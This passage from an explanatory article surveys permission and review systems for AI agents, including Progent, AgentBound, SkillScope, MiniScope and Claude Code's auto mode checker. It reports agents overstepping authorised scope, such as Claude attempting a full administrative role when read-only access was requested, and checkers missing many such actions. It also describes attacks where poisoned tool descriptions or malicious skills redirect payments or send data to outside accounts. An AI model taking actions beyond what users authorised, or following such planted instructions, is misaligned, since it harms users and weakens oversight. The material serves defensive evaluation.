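
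Limits on inputs seem to account for much of the benefit. A simpler defence, which chose the tools for each task but did not restrict how the agent used them, stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks unaided, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Such a system has fewer attacks left to stop when the agent uses a newer model. The benchmarks also test hostile text that an agent encounters during a task, not a harmful skill that the user has chosen. Such a skill can present its harmful step as part of the job, and the model might write a rule that allows it. Most of Progent's failures on ASB were similar, because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions that seemed to fit the user's task.

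AgentBound applies the sandbox approach to MCP servers, the outside tool services that agents call. Each server declares the general kinds of access it needs, such as reading files, and the user approves a specific folder or web address. The server runs in a closed container that blocks everything else. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested the system on malicious servers that they had written or taken from public collections. It stopped all nine attacks that required access beyond what was permitted, including one designed to secretly switch a map service to the attacker's address.

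It stopped none of the attacks that stayed within the permitted access. In one, a poisoned tool description contained an instruction to redirect a cryptocurrency payment made through another tool, which had permission to make payments. The false invoice total would get through for the same reason. Nine attacks is also a small sample, and the researchers checked the declared permissions before the tests. A user who approved the whole documents folder to save time would have less protection.

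SkillScope is designed for skills and sets limits based on the user's request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill that tracks periods of focused work and charts them. When the user asks only to see the chart, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and the user's command history. Sending the report could be legitimate if the user had asked for it.

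They define an action *a* as over-privileged for a request *p* when:

not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*)

SkillScope tests whether a skill takes unnecessary actions. It generates requests that suit the skill, runs it, and runs it again with an action removed. If the skill still does what the user asked, the action is unnecessary. SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%), a count that includes carelessly written skills as well as malicious ones.

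SkillScope then edits the skill so that the extra action runs only when a request calls for it. In tests, this reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56%. However, the researchers exclude behaviour that doesn't appear in the skill's files or in the test runs, so a skill that loads harmful content later could still escape detection.

### What the protection costs

*Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring attacks stopped, legitimate work blocked, user effort and delay. The results for legitimate work are good. Agents using Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, and agents using the edited skills completed every task in SkillScope's evaluation. But these were prepared tasks, and people's real requests are often less clear about what the agent will need.

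Someone also has to write the permissions, and Bühler and colleagues had a model draft them for 296 popular MCP servers. They sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. Of the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the draft and 4 rejected it, which is the basis for the paper's 80.9% accuracy figure. The researchers also compared 48 drafts with lists written by hand, and 96.5% of the entries matched. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a permission that the server needed. Leaving out a needed permission is safer than granting an unnecessary one, but it can stop a legitimate tool from working, and a frustrated user may then allow everything.

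*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the permissions services such as Gmail and Dropbox already offer. The system calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan, asks the user to approve anything new, and blocks calls outside that set. It also holds the user's credentials. When the researchers had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. This is a good reason to use a fixed calculation where the services provide suitable categories.

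Those categories can be broad, though. If a service has one permission for sending email, MiniScope can't limit the agent to one recipient. The invoice skill would need an additional rule like Progent's.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, approval fatigue would remain a serious problem. Progent needed approval for 6% of rule changes, which isn't comparable to MiniScope's share of cases.

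| System | What it limits | Measured protection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tools and their inputs | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or no loss of completed tasks; 6% of rule changes needed approval |
| AgentBound | Files, settings and network addresses | All 9 attacks beyond the limits stopped, none within them | Up to about 0.4 seconds at startup, under a millisecond per operation |
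| SkillScope | Actions that the request doesn't need | 88.56% fewer such actions | All evaluated tasks still completed |
| MiniScope | Permissions on connected accounts | Smallest sufficient set of permissions; attack success not among its main measures | 1% to 6% more delay; confirmation in 18% to 60% of simulated cases |

Delay is clearly not a good reason to avoid narrow permissions. Deciding which permissions a task needs before the agent starts it is a harder problem.

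### How automatic review works

The best-documented form of automatic review is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check, and also edit files inside the current project, because developers can review those edits afterwards. A checking model reviews shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer. It first makes a quick decision that favours blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second step reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but also let through a few additional dangerous ones.

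The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it toward a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which keeps hostile text in them away from the checker. But without them, it may be unable to trace the source of a detail, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel. A separate filter scans incoming content and warns the agent about possible prompt injection.

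The checker has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, use untrusted code or passwords the agent happened to find, or bypass review on shared systems. It treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them. At first it trusts only the current project, but companies can add other code repositories, web domains and storage that they consider their own.

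Some limits apply regardless of the user's intentions. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user's rules that forbid an action or require asking first apply before the checker reviews it. Auto mode suspends very broad rules that allow actions, because they would let most dangerous commands skip the check.

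When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no one is available to answer.

In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode had no written rule for that role, but it blocked this attempted breach of least privilege because the role went far beyond the request.

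Unlike Claude Code's checker, the one in OpenAI's Codex can read shortened tool results and look up facts without changing anything. The checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code sees roughly what Claude Code's does. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes both and compares them with auto mode.

### Miss rates and unstated limits

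In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. Improvements made during outside testing by Apollo Research cut its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on AmPermBench, an independent set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and found that it missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

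These two figures are compatible. The sample of real actions had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for that kind of action could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. AmPermBench is a harder test because its requests leave out details such as whose files the agent may delete. Neither figure is the rate a typical user would experience.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues investigated why ambiguous requests cause so many misses. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the AmPermBench tasks and recorded 143 actions outside the permitted scope. In 132 of these, the action broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result, so the checkers had not been told about it. Neither a stronger checking model nor more information about the files and jobs involved reliably helped.

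The researchers then added one sentence to each request to state the limit, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from one project. The table shows the effect on the same recorded actions.

| Agent | Misses without the limit | Misses with it | Allowed actions blocked without it | Allowed actions blocked with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
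| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is rare because a stricter checker usually blocks more legitimate work too. The sentence also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs that included the limits, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them.

The limits were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but people writing their own limits would leave things out. The Claude Code results are also based on only 24 forbidden actions, and no attacker took part. Even so, automatic review benefits from the same preparation as narrow permissions. An instruction to use only November's invoices and send only the total would give a checker specific limits to enforce.

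Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced. In one run with the limits included, Codex's checker rated 76 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them. For a limit that must always hold, such as a single permitted recipient, a rule in the program is safer than a model's judgement.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, records that a later version extended this to every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. This change brings auto mode to many people who don't write software and whose agents handle email and documents, but the published test results are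 for Claude Code.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier account of how auto mode works, the company called the feature "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems.

### The case for replacing most prompts

Anthropic considers automatic review a large improvement for people who have switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully. Few people seem to read that carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

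A mistaken block also does little harm, because the agent usually tries another method and the user may never notice. A mistaken prompt takes up attention that the user may need for a more important one. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a block.

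Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code submissions. Because these users chose auto mode, they may have been more productive even without it.

### The case for keeping a person on irreversible actions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that even a perfect model can't supply information missing from the user's request. Only the user knows whether an old folder still matters or whether a client should see a draft. The 132 actions that broke unstated limits support this. But the user may not need to be asked at the last moment, since one sentence at the start prevented most of the errors. A late prompt is most useful for limits the user didn't think of in advance.

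The same paper warns that hostile text might fool the checking model as well as the agent. In April 2026, it found that all 21 agent products it examined kept a person involved in some way, though that was before auto mode became a default.

A checker could try to learn what each user wants. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a system on 205 people's decisions about sharing personal data with an agent. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when it decided only cases it was confident about. That accuracy may be good enough for choosing a seat on a flight, but not for sending out medical records, which can't be taken back. The participants often allowed too much or too little, so a system that copies people's choices will copy some of their mistakes.

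Automatic review does make each remaining prompt less valuable, because it has already stopped some of the bad actions. If *r* is the share of wrong actions that the checker misses, the earlier formula, which weighs the loss a prompt might prevent against the cost of interrupting, becomes:

*r* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In the earlier email example, the threshold for asking the user was $200 of damage. A checker that misses 17% of wrong emails raises the threshold to about $1,180, while one that misses 81% raises it to only about $250. With the better checker, the threshold is about $4,300 if the user catches just 13.6% of the wrong emails it misses, instead of half.

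Asking the user to confirm every routine message would therefore be hard to justify when a good checker is in place, but a serious irreversible loss can easily exceed even the highest of these thresholds. The case for asking is stronger when the request is unclear, because checkers miss the most in those cases.

In Claude Code, users can combine methods by leaving auto mode on and adding rules that require a prompt before particular actions. The owner of the invoice skill could let the agent read and add up the invoices unattended, but still see the email before it goes to the accountant.
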